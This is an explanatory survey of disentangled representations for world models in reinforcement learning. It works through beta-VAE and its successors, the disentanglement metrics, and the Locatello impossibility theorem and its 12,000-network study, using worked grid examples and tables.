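# Disentangled Representations and Interpretable World Models in Reinforcement Learning

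## World models, latent states and what disentangled means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which is a compressed internal description of their surroundings together with a rule for how actions change it. The agent can then predict where an action would lead before taking it, which helps when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. Ha and Schmidhuber popularized the idea in its present form in *World Models* (2018), where they trained an agent entirely inside its own model's predictions and then transferred what it had learned to the actual game.

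The internal description is a list of numbers, and usually nobody knows what any one of them stands for. Research on disentangled representations aims to make each number represent one property, such as an object's position or whether a door is open. Researchers hope that people could then inspect a world model, see what it has right, and judge when to trust it.

### A square on a grid

A small example from *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a paper on learning features by acting, illustrates the basic terms. A picture of 12 × 12 pixels shows a 2 × 2 square, which the agent can move up, down, left or right. Suppose the picture also shows a wall that the square cannot cross, placed differently in each game, and that the brightness of the background drifts at random whatever the agent does.

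Each picture is an observation, here 144 brightness values, and each move is an action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what the agent has observed. The usual mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process (MDP). *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

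In the grid, the state consists of the square's position, the wall's position and the brightness, and a single picture shows all three. Often one observation doesn't show the full state. If the square had momentum, for example, a picture would show its position but not its speed. This case is called a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to keep an internal state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes the agent updating that state from its last action and each new observation.

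Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, describe a world model as three functions that run one after another. The encoder compresses the picture into a latent state, a short vector whose entries are called latent dimensions. If the square moves one pixel at a time, it has 11 × 11 = 121 possible positions, so two numbers are enough to describe its position, compared with the 144 numbers in the picture. The transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and, for an acting agent, the chosen action. The decoder turns the predicted latent state back into a picture. Feeding each predicted latent state back into the transition model extends the prediction over many steps. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls an imagined sequence like this a rollout and uses trajectory only for what happens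 in the real environment.

A world model needs more than an encoder. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, asks for a state that summarises more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts the future, and reflects the consequences of actions. An encoder for single images meets none of these requirements. Most early work on disentanglement used single images, so its best-known methods supply at most the encoder.

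### How a decoder can undo any mixing

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input picture. Training lowers the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original picture and the copy. Because the latent state is much smaller than the picture, the encoder has to capture what varies between pictures, but nothing in the training pushes it to put the horizontal position x in one dimension and the vertical position y in another.

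*Independently Controllable Factors* gives the reason in one line. If f is the encoder, g the decoder and p the picture, the copy is g(f(p)). Suppose the encoder also applies any invertible remixing T to the latent state, and the decoder first applies the inverse, T⁻¹. The copy is then g(T⁻¹(T(f(p)))). Since T⁻¹ cancels T, this equals g(f(p)), so the copy and its error are unchanged.

Suppose the square is at x = 3, y = 7, and T replaces these coordinates with their sum and difference, u = 10 and v = −4. The decoder can recover x as (u + v)/2 = 3 and y as (u − v)/2 = 7, and then draw the same image as before. But a person cannot read x or y from either u or v alone, and a single step to the right changes both u and v.

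Adding a transition model does not help distinguish the original code from the mixed one. In the original code, a step to the right adds 1 to x. In the mixed code, it adds 1 to both u and v, and a step up adds 1 to u and subtracts 1 from v. The mixed code's rules are as simple and accurate as the original's. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues make the same point for transitions that involve chance, where a remix that preserves volume, such as a rotation, fits the observed transitions exactly as well as the true factors do.

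The argument assumes networks flexible enough to absorb T and its inverse. A real network has a fixed size and a particular training procedure, so it may learn some codes more easily than others. But there is little reason to think the easy codes are the ones people can read. Peper and colleagues argue that ordinary latent states are opaque because deep networks tend to spread each feature over many latent variables. Separating x and y therefore requires adding something to the training, such as beta-VAE's penalty, which favours independent latent dimensions.

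### Factors, and what counts as separating them

A factor of variation is one underlying property of a scene that can change. In the grid, the factors are the square's x and y coordinates, the wall's position, and the brightness. The essay *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* uses 3D Shapes, a common test set of still images, as its illustration. The six factors in 3D Shapes are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation.

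A disentangled representation is a latent state in which each factor has its own dimension or block of dimensions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor in the representation. They add that no formal definition is generally accepted. One reason is that the word covers several requirements, which *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) lists separately. Modularity requires that each latent dimension capture at most one factor, and compactness that each factor sit in a single dimension. Explicitness requires that the state keep all the relevant information about the factors. A latent state that held x twice and y once would be modular but not compact. One that held only x would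 not be explicit, because it would have lost y. The mixed pair (u, v) is explicit, because it loses nothing, but it is neither modular nor compact.

Explicitness also distinguishes disentangling from the related goal of invariance. A disentangled state keeps the brightness in a separate part of the state, whereas a state invariant to brightness ignores it. *Representation Learning* (2012), an early statement of the aim, recommends disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

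Disentanglement can also be partial. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) uses "complete" for a one-to-one match between latent dimensions and true factors, and "partial" for anything between that and a full mixture. A latent state that mixed x with y but kept brightness separate would be partially disentangled, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model represents the fading light.

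For an agent, the most important division among factors is between those its actions can change, called controllable, and those they can't. A factor is independently controllable if some policy changes it while leaving the others nearly fixed. Selectivity measures this as the share of the total change in the latent state that falls on the feature a policy targets. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. The lamp's weight and shape are also factors, but neither switch changes them. In the grid, x and y are independently controllable, and the wall and the brightness are not.

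Features that the agent cannot control can still matter. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022) point out in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* that predicting where a move in a maze will take the agent requires knowing where the walls are. Controllability depends on which actions the agent has. If its four moves were diagonal, each would change either x + y or x − y but not both, so the "mixed" code would be the one that matched its controls.

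Identifiability is a guarantee that the true factors can be recovered from the data, up to harmless changes. *DCI-ES* (2022) gives the usual version, which requires that c_j = h_j(z_π(j)) for every j. Here z is the list of true factors, c is the list of learned numbers, π is a reordering of the factors, and each h_j is an invertible function of one number. If the true factors are x and y, the pair (y, 2x + 5) meets this condition because it only swaps, stretches and shifts them, but (x + y, x − y) fails because each number mixes both factors.

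Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Independence* that without identifiability, different training runs may encode incompatible factors. A person who had worked out that a model's third latent dimension tracks brightness would have to start again after every retraining, and might find no such dimension. An identifiability guarantee holds for a class of models under stated assumptions, so it does not certify any particular trained network.

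An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a method or a data set, that makes the method select one solution among many that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues distinguish the model's bias, which singles out certain solutions, from the structure the data must have for those solutions to be the true ones. In the grid, a method that favours codes in which each action changes few numbers would correctly choose (x, y) over (u, v). But if the background grew one unit brighter with every step up, the same method would store brightness minus height, which a step up leaves unchanged, instead of brightness itself.

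### Probes and R²

Researchers can also leave the latent state as it is and try to read it afterwards with a probe. A probe is a small predictor, trained after the main network is finished and frozen, that estimates a known quantity from the latent state. For the grid, they would collect pictures with known x, run them through the encoder, and train the probe to predict x from the resulting latent states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, distinguishes linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the latent dimensions, from probes with hidden layers, which can also find nonlinear relationships.

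The usual score for such a probe is R², the fraction of a quantity's variance that the predictions explain. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared distances from their average. Suppose the true positions are 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels. Their average is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 20. If a probe is off by one pixel each time, its squared errors add up to 4, so its R² is 0.8. Guessing 5 every time scores 0, and on new data a bad probe can score below 0.

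A high R² for the whole latent state does not show that the state is disentangled. A linear probe reads x perfectly from the mixed pair, as (u + v)/2. The difference appears only when each dimension gets a probe of its own. If the square visits all 121 places equally often, the best possible scores are these:

| Latent dimension | R² for x | R² for y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| x + y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
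| x − y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Probing also requires researchers to know the quantity already and think to look for it. A powerful probe may memorise its training examples, so some researchers train a second probe on randomised labels to measure how well memorisation alone performs. The main caution in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) is that a successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not whether the network uses it.

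### Four things a person may want from a world model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and that the term covers several distinct ideas. For world models, it helps to distinguish four aims.

The simplest thing a person may want from the model is to read its state, such as where it places the square. A person may also want to see which variables affect which others. The next x depends on the current position, the wall and the action, while the next brightness depends only on the current brightness. A factored MDP represents this structure by writing the transition function as a product with one term per factor, where each term depends on only a few factors. A third aim is to predict the model's failures, for instance that its forecasts go wrong whenever the square touches the wall. Finally, a person may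 want grounds for relying on the model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to a particular contract, and that the contract should be explicit. One such contract would be that the predicted position stays within one pixel of the true position for ten steps.

A world model can have a latent state that is easy to read and still make wrong forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) construct such a case in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They take the true physical state as the latent state, so that a probe can read it perfectly, and then add noise to the transitions, which makes the forecasts wrong.

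Conversely, users may be able to learn where a model fails from a log of its past errors, even if nobody can interpret any of its latent dimensions. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose users have learned which kinds of cases it gets right and can rely on it for those. Lipton observes that if trust meant only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would need no interpretation.

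People may also trust a model without grounds, even when they cannot anticipate its behaviour. A tidy, labelled state might encourage this, because someone who sees the correct x on a screen may stop worrying about forecasts that nobody has checked. Published tests of world models do not all measure the same thing, so two groups could each report an interpretable world model after testing quite different properties. *RolloutFaith* (2026) lists tests of what the state encodes, whether outputs stay consistent when objects disappear from view and return, whether predicted states show the commanded action being carried out, and whether an intervention has the same effect in the model's predictions as in reality.

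This leaves two questions. The first is how learning from action differs from learning from images. Much of the work on still images assumes that the factors vary independently. An agent's images come in sequence, each much like the last, and its own behavior correlates the factors. For example, an agent that keeps heading for a reward in the top right corner will mostly see high x along with high y. This is awkward for methods that rely on statistical independence. But an agent can also press "right" and see what changes, which a fixed set of images does not allow. The second question is whether a separated state actually helps people inspect a world model and know when to trust it, or whether a good probe on a mixed state would work just as well.

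## How beta-VAE separates factors in still images

Beta-VAE is the best-known attempt to separate factors by statistical independence. It learns from unlabelled images, with no actions and no order in time. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *β-VAE*. It differs from an existing network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), by one number in the training objective.

### A noisy code for each image

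An ordinary autoencoder encodes each image as a single point in the latent space, while a VAE encodes it as a probability distribution. For each latent dimension j, the VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, which define a Gaussian. The decoder receives a random sample from these Gaussians, z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, where ε_j is standard Gaussian noise, so it has to reconstruct the image from a noisy version of its code.

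Write q(z|i) for the cloud that belongs to image i. Training maximises

E[log p(i|z)] − KL(q(z|i) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, called the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the noise. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. The prior, p(z), is a fixed distribution in which every latent dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is called factorised because its dimensions are independent. For Gaussians, the divergence is ½ Σ (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1), summed over the latent dimensions.

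If one latent dimension encodes the horizontal position of the square on the grid, and the 11 positions are evenly spaced and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring positions lie about 0.32 apart. For a position one unit from the centre, noise of σ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.31 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and the decoder can easily distinguish neighbouring positions. Noise of σ = 0.5 lowers the penalty to 0.82 nats, but the decoder will often draw the square a column or two off. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image has no penalty and carries no information.

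Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent dimension as a noisy channel. The KL term, averaged over images, is an upper limit on how much information the channels can pass on per image. The paper also explains why training tends to place similar images close together in the latent space. When the distributions for two images overlap, the decoder will sometimes mistake one image for the other, and the mistake adds least to the reconstruction error if the two look alike.

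### What raising beta does

Beta-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β:

E[log p(i|z)] − β KL(q(z|i) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, the beta-VAE objective is that of the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues derived it by maximizing reconstruction quality subject to a cap on the KL term, and β is the multiplier that enforces the cap. Raising β widens the distributions the encoder assigns to images or brings them closer together, so the codes carry less information and the reconstructions become blurrier. It also pulls the codes towards a prior with independent dimensions. Higgins and colleagues expected the most efficient code under these limits to give each independent factor its own dimension.

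Burgess and colleagues illustrated the effect with images of a blurry spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latent dimensions, and small steps in the latent space sometimes made the spot jump. With β = 150, the network used two dimensions and the spot moved smoothly.

Burgess and colleagues also measured which factors the network keeps when capacity is scarce. They used dSprites, a set of 737,280 images that Higgins and colleagues had made by combining three shapes with 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors, let it add noise to each one, and slowly raised the total information it could pass to the decoder. At 3.1 nats, only position was right in the reconstructions. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation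 by 23.8. The factors appeared in order of how many pixels come out wrong without them, which may have little to do with how much they matter. Higgins and colleagues likewise found that a high β can lose factors that change few pixels. An agent that relies on such a model could miss a small warning light or a key on the floor.

Factors separate best within a middle range of β. Below that range, the network has spare capacity and mixes factors. Above it, the network has too little capacity for all the factors and squeezes several into one dimension. The best value varies widely between data sets. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for dSprites, 5 for pictures of chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They suggest choosing β with a partly labelled data set or by looking at the results. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic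 Feedback* (2024) still calls finding the optimal β practically intractable.

### Judging whether the factors came apart

The simplest check is a latent traversal, in which a researcher encodes an image, moves one latent dimension from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looks at the decoded images. In Higgins and colleagues' traversals of the chair images, separate dimensions of beta-VAE changed viewing angle, chair width and leg style, whereas the ordinary VAE changed width and leg style together. One traversal produced an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training images. Traversals need no labels, but they depend on the viewer's judgment and on which images the researcher picks.

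Higgins and colleagues also proposed a numerical score, now usually called the beta-VAE score. It requires a data set with known factors:

1. Pick one factor at random, say size.
2. Generate a pair of images that agree in size and differ at random in everything else.
3. Encode both and take the absolute difference in each latent dimension.
4. Average these differences over many such pairs.
5. Train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from the averages, and report its accuracy.

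If one dimension encodes size, its average difference will be close to zero, which makes classification easy. On dSprites, beta-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2% and the ordinary VAE scored 61.6%. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older linear method, scored 84.9%.

These figures have not held up well. In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network and got a median of 95.2%, but some bad runs pulled the mean down to 89.1%, about the same as their PCA baseline. They point out that the original figure leaves out the worst half of the runs and that the test skipped shape as a factor. With shape included, their median fell to 76.6%. A convolutional network, which is better suited to images, often came near 100% on the four factors other than shape. But in the traversals of their high-scoring models, generally only two of the five dimensions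 looked well learned. On a harder set of rendered robot scenes, β = 0.1 scored best, a weaker penalty than the ordinary VAE's.

The score can also be perfect when every latent dimension mixes the factors. Suppose x varies more than y, and the latent state holds x + y and x − y. When a pair of images shares x, both dimensions differ only by the change in y, which is small on average. When the pair shares y, both differ by the change in x, which is larger on average. A linear classifier can separate the two cases by the size of the differences.

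Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) to catch such cases. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, they find the two latent dimensions that share the most information with it and subtract the second figure from the first. They divide the gap by the factor's entropy, which is its total uncertainty, and average over the factors:

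MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(best dimension; v_k) − I(second-best; v_k)] / H(v_k),

where K is the number of factors and v_k is the k-th factor.

For a calculation by hand, shrink the grid until x and y can each be only 0 or 1, with all four positions equally likely. Each factor then has an entropy of 1 bit. The sum x + y is 0 a quarter of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and 1 the remaining half. A sum of 0 or 2 settles what x is, and a sum of 1 leaves it completely open. The sum therefore shares 0.5 bits with x, and by the same reasoning so does the difference x − y. Four possible latent states score as follows:

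| Latent state | Gap for x | Gap for y | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x, x + y) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (x, x, y) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (x + y, x − y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed pair now gets zero, as it should. But the two middle rows tie, although a person could easily read the state (x, x, y). The MIG lowers the score for storing a factor twice, just as it does for mixing factors.

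DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, measures these faults separately. A researcher trains a predictor for each factor on the whole latent state and records how heavily the predictor relies on each dimension. These records give a disentanglement score, which measures modularity, and a completeness score, which measures compactness. The accuracy of the predictions, called informativeness, measures explicitness. The state (x, x, y) would get the maximum disentanglement score, but a lower completeness score if the predictor of x used both copies.

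All three numerical measures need the true factors. Researchers have these for images they generated themselves, but rarely for a robot's camera.

### The three parts of the KL penalty

A KL penalty towards an independent prior sounds as if it should penalise dependence between latent dimensions. Chen and colleagues worked out how much of it does. They average the penalty over all images and write q(z) for the aggregate, the distribution of codes across the whole data set. The ratio inside the KL term then splits into three:

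q(z|i)/p(z) = [q(z|i)/q(z)] × [q(z)/∏ q(z_j)] × [∏ q(z_j)/∏ p(z_j)].

Taking logarithms and averaging turns the product into a sum:

average KL = I(z; i) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

The first part is the mutual information between codes and images, which measures how much you can learn from a code about which image it came from. The second is the total correlation, which measures how far the aggregate distribution of codes is from what it would be if its dimensions were independent. The last is the per-dimension KL, which measures how far each dimension on its own is from a standard normal distribution.

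An example with two latent dimensions shows how total correlation and mutual information trade off. Each dimension's aggregate distribution matches the prior exactly, the noise variance is 0.25, and the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.6. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation for Gaussians as half the logarithm of the ratio of the product of the variances to the determinant of the covariance matrix. Here it is 0.22 nats. The mutual information is 1.16 nats, the per-dimension KL is zero, and the sum is 1.39 nats. If the correlation is removed and everything else stays the same, the total correlation falls to zero, the mutual information rises to 1.39 nats, and the sum does not change.

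For the same KL penalty, the independent code in this example carries more information about the image, which allows a better reconstruction. Beta-VAE therefore encourages independence indirectly, but a higher β also reduces the mutual information that reconstruction needs.

Several successors differ mainly in which part they penalise more heavily:

| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension KL |
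|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |

FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih's *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), and Chen and colleagues' beta-TCVAE have the same objective when β = 1 + γ. They differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which can't be computed exactly during training because it depends on every image in the data set. FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real codes from fake ones made by shuffling each latent dimension separately across a batch of images. If the second network can't distinguish them, the dimensions are independent. Beta-TCVAE estimates the total correlation with a weighted formula on each batch and needs no second network.

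DIP-VAE, from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), penalises the distance between the aggregate posterior and the prior. When this distance is a KL divergence, it equals the total correlation plus the per-dimension KL, which gives the weights in the table. In practice, DIP-VAE approximates the penalty by matching simple statistics of the two distributions, such as covariances.

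The capacity-annealed version of beta-VAE, by Burgess and colleagues, keeps the three parts of the KL term together and changes their target, so it does not fit in the table. Its penalty is γ |KL − C|, where C is the amount of information the code should carry. For dSprites, they raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps so that the network could learn position first and add the other factors one at a time. The final reconstructions were sharp because C was high by then. However, someone has to set the schedule by hand to suit the data set.

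Penalising only total correlation helps. Kim and Mnih report better separation than beta-VAE at the same reconstruction quality, and Chen and colleagues found higher MIG scores than beta-VAE's at large β. But about half of beta-TCVAE's runs could still turn out poorly. Chen and colleagues also trained on images of faces in which some poses were up to four times as common as others. Good runs still occurred, but less often when the sampling was uneven, and an agent's own behaviour makes its images uneven in the same way.

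Kim and Mnih add that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful separation. If x and y are independent Gaussians with equal variance, then x + y and x − y are also independent, so both pairs have a total correlation of zero. Something other than independence must lead these networks to learn one pair rather than the other.

### Why the latent dimensions line up with the factors

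*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the preference to a computational shortcut. The prior is round, so rotating it doesn't change it. If the encoder could output Gaussians of any shape, rotating the codes would leave both terms of the objective unchanged, because the decoder could undo the rotation. But the standard encoder adds noise to each dimension independently, so its Gaussians can stretch along the latent axes but cannot tilt. Programmers probably adopted this restriction, called a diagonal posterior, for convenience.

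The restriction matters because some latent dimensions affect the image more strongly than others. Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two latent numbers and an image of three pixels. Noise with variance a in the first number and b in the second produces an average squared error of 50a + 3b. The KL term depends on the logarithms of the variances, so the product ab is fixed for a given penalty. When ab = 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, and reaching it requires much less noise in the first number, which has more influence on the image, than in the second.

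If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the same noise produces an error of 30.5a + 22.5b, whose minimum is about 52.4. Each number now has a moderate effect on the image, so giving one of them more noise helps little. The rotated code holds the same information and has the same penalty, but its error is more than twice as large.

Principal component analysis similarly finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, in the best solutions to a simplified version of the objective, small changes to different latent dimensions change the decoded image in perpendicular directions. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), by the same three researchers, showed that the latent dimensions of a purely linear VAE align with the principal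 components. A nonlinear VAE does something similar locally, and its directions can differ between regions of the data.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues built a beta-VAE whose encoder could output Gaussians with full covariance matrices, not just diagonal ones. On dSprites, its separation score, a variant of the MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the standard beta-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. Removing the diagonal restriction therefore eliminated most of the beta-VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder, even though the KL penalty remained.

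β-VAE's preference for (x, y) over a rotated pair of axes disappears when both dimensions affect the image equally. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) shows that a diagonal Gaussian posterior rules out rotated solutions only where the noise variances differ. Moving a square sideways changes as many pixels as moving it up, so this result alone gives little reason to expect the network to learn (x, y) rather than a rotated pair. Higgins and colleagues still found position dimensions that matched the horizontal and vertical axes, and they write that such a match is very common in practice but not guaranteed.

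This is why the latent dimensions follow directions of differing variance. Whether those directions match the factors a person would name depends on the images.

### Slightly altered images that break the separation

Zietlow and colleagues tested that dependence by changing the images while keeping their factors the same. They trained beta-VAE many times, selected some runs that had separated the factors well and some that had mixed them, and froze the encoders of both groups. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image so that the mixed codes became better for reconstruction and the separated codes became worse. The pattern depended only on the image's true factors and changed no pixel by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

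Each altered image still had the same shape, size, colours and orientation as before, and the factors were still independent across the data set. If independence were what made the methods work, they should have done about as well as before. Zietlow and colleagues trained new models from scratch, ten times per setting, and also tried random noise of the same strength as a control. For 3D Shapes the average MIG scores were:

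| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Scores collapsed for all four VAE methods, including the two that penalise total correlation directly. SlowVAE's score fell even though it also learns from the order of images in time and has been proved identifiable under its assumptions. Only permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which uses time order too but is not a VAE, avoided the collapse. Retuning the methods restored the separation only at very high penalties, where the models began to drop factors.

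The results for dSprites are less clear. Beta-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14, probably by hiding factors that change few pixels. FactorVAE did slightly worse with random noise than with the designed pattern. The results also depend on the measure. On 3D Shapes, beta-VAE's DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.73 to 0.43, and random noise accounted for more than half of that drop.

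The pattern is artificial, since Zietlow and colleagues designed it to defeat these methods and no camera adds anything like it. The original images are artificial too, and their simple rendered shapes happen to vary in directions that suit a VAE. Locatello and colleagues had already proved that unlabelled images cannot determine the factors without some inductive bias, and this experiment identifies one that the VAE methods rely on. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world images share this structure.

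## The study of 12,000 image models and the proof behind it

Beta-VAE separates factors when the directions it favours happen to match the factors in the images. Locatello and colleagues proved that every method that learns from unlabelled images needs a similar match. They then trained more than 12,000 networks to test how reliably existing methods separate factors in practice.

### Two sets of factors behind the same images

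Suppose that a blurry spot moves over a plain background. Its horizontal position a and vertical position b are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder g turns the pair (a, b) into a picture. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (a − b)/√2, v = (a + b)/√2.

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (a, b). A second decoder that rotates (u, v) back and then applies g will produce the same distribution of pictures as the first.

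But each factor now affects both latent dimensions. When the spot moves one unit to the right, u and v both rise by 0.71. When it moves one unit up, u falls by 0.71 and v rises by 0.71.

Suppose a method that uses only the pictures recovers a and b perfectly. If the true factors had been u and v, the method would have received the same pictures and produced the same output, so each of its latent dimensions would have mixed u and v. No such method can be right in both cases. A larger data set would not help, because both pairs of factors produce the same distribution of pictures.

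Gaussians are a convenient example because their joint distribution is round, but the theorem covers any independent factors that have a probability density. Let z be a list of d > 1 such factors, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z to itself, with two properties:

- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.
- f(z) has the same distribution as z.

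Under the first property, a small change in any one factor changes all the new numbers. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with zero probability.

The proof turns the general case into the Gaussian one. Suppose there are two factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, with values 0.84 and 0.50:

1. Replace each value by its quantile, which is the fraction of the distribution below it. For these uniform factors, nothing changes.
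2. Replace each quantile by the standard Gaussian value with the same quantile. This gives (1, 0).
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71).
4. Undo the first two steps, which gives (0.76, 0.76).

If the second factor rises from 0.50 to 0.84 and the first doesn't change, the same steps lead to (0.50, 0.92). Changing one factor changed both new numbers, yet pairs made this way still fill the unit square evenly. Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many such functions.

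Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved a similar result in 1999 for independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent signals from their mixtures. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction that mixes every factor with every other.

The theorem shows that no method can be guaranteed to work for every process that might have made the images if it uses only unlabelled, unordered images and assumes only that the factors are independent. A method can still succeed on particular images whose structure suits its inductive bias. The theorem does not cover methods that also use labels, order in time or an agent's actions, because these add information that the images lack. It also gives no estimate of how often a practical method will fail on ordinary data.

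### What the 12,000 networks showed

To measure that, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: beta-VAE, its capacity-annealed version, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They tried each method at six regularisation strengths (six values of β for beta-VAE, for example) and ran each setting with 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, including those that set the network's starting weights. Across seven data sets, this makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 networks. Repeating the work would take one graphics processor about two and a half years.

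The data sets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, images of cars (Cars3D), images of toys (SmallNORB) and three new variants of dSprites. The variants had coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Every network had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions. The researchers fixed this design in advance and scored the networks with six metrics, including the beta-VAE score, the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

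The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the training choices. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor strength scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good strength.

These averages hide large differences between data sets. Averaging the published figures over the six metrics gives:

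| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| dSprites, coloured | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| dSprites, noisy | 19% | 32% | 68% |

So the choice of method mattered a good deal on two data sets and little on the others. The high figure for the *Scream* images may reflect one weak method rather than an especially good one, since the capacity-annealed version did badly there. The figures also depend on the six strengths tested, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might have done better at other strengths.

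The disentanglement metrics require the true factors, so users who don't have them need another way to recognise an unlucky run. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked whether quantities that users can compute without those factors, such as the reconstruction error, the KL penalty or the estimated total correlation, predict the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no clear pattern.

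A user might instead tune a method on a labelled data set and use the same settings on a new one. To test this, the researchers picked the method and strength that scored best on one data set, under one metric and with one seed. They then compared a network with those settings to a randomly chosen one, 10,000 times. They counted ties as wins, so guessing would succeed at least half the time. On a different data set, the chosen settings won 59.3% of the time under the same metric and 54.9% under a different one.

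Even on the same data set and under the same metric, the best settings found using labels beat a random choice only 80.7% of the time when the seed was new.

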